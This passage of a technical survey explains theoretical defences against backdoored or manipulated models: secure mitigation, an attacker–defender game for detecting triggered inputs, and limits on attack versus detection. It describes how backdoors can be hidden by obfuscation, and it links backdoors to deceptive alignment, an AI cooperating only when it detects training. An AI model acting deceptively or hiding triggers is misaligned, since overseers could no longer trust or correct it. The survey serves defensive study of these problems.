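The manipulator then gains almost nothing by supplying one accurate model instead of another, because the client ends up with essentially the same model either way. Under this definition, the supplier has not influenced what the model predicts, but the model may still be wrong about the target.

The client can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled cases, so it does not have to trust the supplier, but it must assume that the data have a certain structure. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model would, since otherwise the client could discard the supplied model and train its own.

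Global mitigators produce a complete clean model, and local mitigators produce only the clean model's answer for one input.

### Rebuilding a whole classifier

The global result applies to classifiers whose inputs are n yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of products of them. Take a rule that approves applicants (an output of 1) only if they have a job (a = 1) and have never defaulted (b = 1). It equals

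−½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

For an applicant with a job and a past default, this gives −½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, a rejection. These weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least τ, so this rule is 0.5-heavy.

The mitigator of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues has three steps:

1. It queries the supplied model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a method from cryptography, and lists the products with large weights. The list includes every product with a weight of at least 2τ/3 and none with a weight below τ/2.
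2. It estimates the weight of each listed product from the client's own labelled cases, without using the supplied model.
3. It adds up the weighted products and returns the sign of the sum.

A backdoor could affect the result only through the list in step 1. But if the supplied model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true function's. A product with a true weight of at least τ then has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model and is listed, while a product with a true weight of zero has at most τ/3 and is left out. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore leads to the same list, except with negligible probability, and everything else in the result comes from the client's own data.

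This guarantee is very strong, since even an observer with unlimited computing power could learn almost nothing from the output about which model the supplier delivered. But it holds only if every combination of features is equally likely, which is far from true of real loan applicants. The labels must also agree with some τ-heavy function on all but a fraction (τ/12)² of cases, and the supplied model's error rate must not exceed that fraction. The limit is 0.17% for the rule about jobs and defaults, and only 0.7% even for the largest possible τ, which is 1.

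The limit gets stricter as the rule gets more complicated. A decision tree four levels deep on 16 features is guaranteed to be only 0.125-heavy, so the supplied model may be wrong on at most one input in 9,216, or 7 of the 65,536 possible applications.

If the conditions hold, mitigation can be much faster than learning. For trees of depth log₂ n, mitigation takes time polynomial in n. The standard method for learning such functions from random cases alone takes about n^(log n) time, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

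### Correcting a single prediction

The local results are for models that predict a number, such as an insurance customer's yearly claims, from n numerical features. If the true relationship is close to linear, the client can correct the prediction for one target without rebuilding the model:

1. Draw a random input and the line that runs from the target through it to the edge of the range of possible inputs.
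2. Pick a second random point on that line.
3. Query the model at both points, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to the target.
4. Repeat with new points, leave out pairs that are too close together, and take the median.

If the points are at distances r and r′ from the target and the model's answers there are y and y′, the estimate in step 3 is

(r·y′ − r′·y)/(r − r′)

Suppose the model predicts claims of $540 at a distance of 0.8 and $500 at a distance of 0.6. The estimate for the target is (0.8 × 500 − 0.6 × 540)/0.2 = $380. A manipulator who edited the model to predict $700 for this customer would not change the estimate, because the method doesn't query the target.

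Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues pick the second point on the line with a probability that rises steeply with distance from the target, which makes it as typical an input as the first. Suppose instead that every point on the line were equally likely, and that the inputs had 20 features and filled a ball centred on the target. The second point would fall within half the radius half the time, but that inner region holds only about a millionth (1/2²⁰) of the ball's volume. A manipulator could corrupt all of it without a noticeable loss of accuracy and spoil half the pairs.

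The drawback is that in many dimensions, nearly all points are close to the edge. With 20 features, half of the points lie between 93% and 99% of the way to the edge. The two points are then close together, so extending the line through them back to the target magnifies any errors in the two answers. The error grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, n.

Theorem 7.1 explains this. It guarantees a prediction within δ of the ideal one only if at least 99% of true values lie within δ/(20n) of a linear formula and at least 99% of the model's predictions lie within δ/(20n) of the true values. With n = 20 features and δ = $50, δ/(20n) is 12.5 cents. Hardly any data about people are that regular, and the theorem excludes yes-or-no outcomes such as loan repayment unless they are almost entirely predictable.

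The method needs at most 6,400 queries to bring the chance of failure below 0.02%, however many features there are, and it needs labelled cases only to check the model's accuracy. Learning a linear formula from scratch takes at least about as many labelled cases as there are features. With 20 features that is easy, so a client would probably fit its own model instead. The method would save work only with a very large number of features.

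The manipulator also keeps some influence. Within the margin of δ, the supplier can still decide exactly where the prediction falls, which is enough to decide a borderline case if the client compares the prediction with a threshold. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues offer two remedies:

- **Random rounding.** The client adds a random offset to the prediction and rounds it down to a multiple of, say, 10δ. The supplier can then change the distribution of the result by at most about 10%, but the rounding can add an error of up to 10δ.
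- **Removing the bias.** The client compares the model with its own labelled cases to estimate any systematic error, then subtracts it. If the noise in the true values is symmetric and unrelated to the features, the supplier can make the prediction more variable but cannot shift its average up or down.

The second remedy (Theorem 7.7) also magnifies errors less as n grows. But its stated bound on the chance of failure falls below 5% only with more than 10³⁰ labelled cases, though the method may work much better than this bound guarantees.

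For a polynomial of degree d, the client queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through the answers. This takes a number of queries proportional to d and independent of n, whereas learning the polynomial from scratch takes a number of cases that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d. The error can grow by a factor of up to

4(80nd²)^d

which is about 160 million for 20 features and degree 2. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the client wants the true polynomial's value at the target. Two polynomials can be almost equal over nearly the whole ball but differ by 1 at its centre, so answers from typical points barely distinguish them.

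### Why the data must have some structure

No mitigator can beat retraining on every kind of data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show this by considering labels that are each assigned independently at random. The model's answer about one input then reveals nothing about any other input. A mitigator that uses k labelled cases and q queries can do no better than memorise k + q answers and guess the rest. A client without the model could do as well by collecting about 2(k + q) labelled cases, so the supplied model helps very little. Godinot and colleagues found the same obstacle for auditors who query very flexible models.

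An assumption about the labels is not always enough. A 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman implies that queries add almost nothing to a method that must work for every distribution of inputs, because the client could collect a sample of labelled cases, treat it as the whole population, and answer all the method's queries from it. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that inputs are spread evenly over a known range.

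Self-correction could be useful even if real data do not fit these assumptions exactly, but there is little evidence either way. The 2024 paper is entirely theoretical and calls its results preliminary. Alam and Saalmann's notes on an April 2026 lecture by Vafa, who co-wrote the paper, still list how well such methods work in practice as an open question. Other open questions are whether smoothing and self-correction can be combined, and whether natural language has any structure that self-correction could use.

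### Whether mitigation would undo soft manipulation

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that chooses among sufficiently accurate models for adversarial reasons. This definition covers soft manipulation. A secure mitigator would undo that choice and remove any edit or signature verifier, because its output does not depend on which accurate model it receives. Proof of training does not provide this protection.

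But the known theorems apply only where few predictions could be manipulated. The global result requires an error rate of at most 0.7%, and two models that accurate can disagree on at most 1.4% of inputs. For the much less accurate COMPAS classifiers of Marx and colleagues, disagreement could reach 17%. Soft manipulation is easiest on noisy data like these, and no known mitigator offers a guarantee there.

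A mitigator that worked on noisy data would still leave the developer some control over predictions. The developer usually chooses the outcome to predict, the features and the population, and the ideal model depends on all three. A developer who also ran the mitigator could keep rerunning it on newly drawn labelled cases until a borderline applicant got the desired result. To prevent this, someone independent would have to draw the cases and run the mitigator only once.

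### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They describe a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original model f from a known class of models.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
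3. The attacker picks a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender has white-box access to the model but never sees the original. The trigger x* must be random, and the attacker must choose the original model f before seeing x*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a model that already treats x* as an exception and "backdoor" it by removing the exception. The defender could not tell which of the two models came first.

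This approach differs from secure mitigation in several ways.

| | Secure mitigation | Attacker-defender game |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Chosen by the manipulator | Chosen by chance |
| Data | Outside the manipulator's control | Chosen by the attacker |
| True labels | May be noisy | Match the original model exactly |
| Defender's access | Black-box, sometimes with true labels | White-box, without true labels |
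| Goal | The same answer whichever accurate model the supplier delivers | Recognising the trigger |

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no. For linear classifiers with 20 features it is 21. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender wins with a probability of about

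1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε

and never less than ½, which it can achieve by guessing.

The defender uses the suspect model to label a random sample, trains a new model on the sample, and compares the two models' answers on the input it was given. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect one. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. If ε is one in a million, for example, the defender can use about 200,000 inputs per sample. For linear classifiers with 20 features, the defender would then be wrong about 0.03% of the time.

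The same result suggests why hard manipulation is difficult to counter. Theorem 4.1 of Chou and colleagues requires the N scored people's vectors to be linearly independent. The editable weights can then give these people any combination of decisions, so the VC dimension is at least N. Reversing one of the N decisions changes a share 1/N of them, so the VC dimension times this share is at least 1. In the worst case, where every combination of decisions is equally plausible, even a defender with unlimited computing power can only guess. Real decisions follow patterns, so an auditor might do better, but a single exception need not look strange in a model this flexible.

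Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders with limited computing power, any class of models that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend if ε is small enough. Some classes are efficient to defend but not efficient to learn. They also prove that obfuscation can defeat every efficient defence, which is the result that Kaneko cites. In that proof, the attacker takes a program whose function looks random, reverses its answer for one input, and obfuscates the modified program to hide the change.

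Decision trees allow a much faster defence than relearning the model. Suppose inputs are yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely, and trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf at depth k receives 1/2ᵏ of inputs. If the original and manipulated trees differ on at most one input in a billion, the depths of the two leaves that x* reaches must add up to at least 30, so at least one leaf is 15 or more levels deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree at most about 3% of the time, so if x* is random, the deep leaf is usually in the manipulated tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that lands in a leaf 15 or more levels deep, which takes no longer than making the prediction.

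Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the trigger is not guaranteed to be random in this case. They find it unsatisfying to defend against deception by relearning the model, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, such as the check on leaf depth, but they have few examples.

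### Answering correctly or raising an alarm

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) counts a defender as successful if it either answers most of an attacker's inputs correctly, which is a form of mitigation, or flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs, which is detection. The defender trains its own model, so the danger comes from manipulated inputs rather than a dishonest supplier.

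For classification, they prove that one side or the other must have a winning strategy if it has enough of an advantage in computing power. Roughly speaking, if one side can use S operations and its opponents far fewer than √S, then for any task that is easy enough to learn, at least one of the following exists:

- an attack that fools every such defender without raising the alarm, or
- a published model and flagging rule that withstand every such attacker.

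With S at a trillion, the opponents would be limited to well under a million operations.

The guarantees are weak, though they improve on earlier ones. For one choice of settings, either the attack makes defenders wrong on at least 21% of inputs while changing the rate of flags by at most 2 percentage points, or there is a defence that limits every attacker to errors on at most 54% of inputs unless the attacker changes the rate of flags by at least 0.1 points. For a yes-or-no decision, an error rate of 54% is worse than guessing. Other settings lower this limit to 25%, but the change in the rate of flags may then be as small as 0.005 points. These figures are averages over a batch of inputs, so an attacker who needs only one wrong decision could get it without breaking either guarantee.

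The result does not extend to generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct artificial generative tasks on which a defender that does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attackers that would defeat any fixed model published in advance. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Smoothing and local mitigation also run after the input arrives, but they are mainly methods for classification and numerical prediction. Gluch and colleagues do not prove that waiting for the input helps the defender on those tasks.
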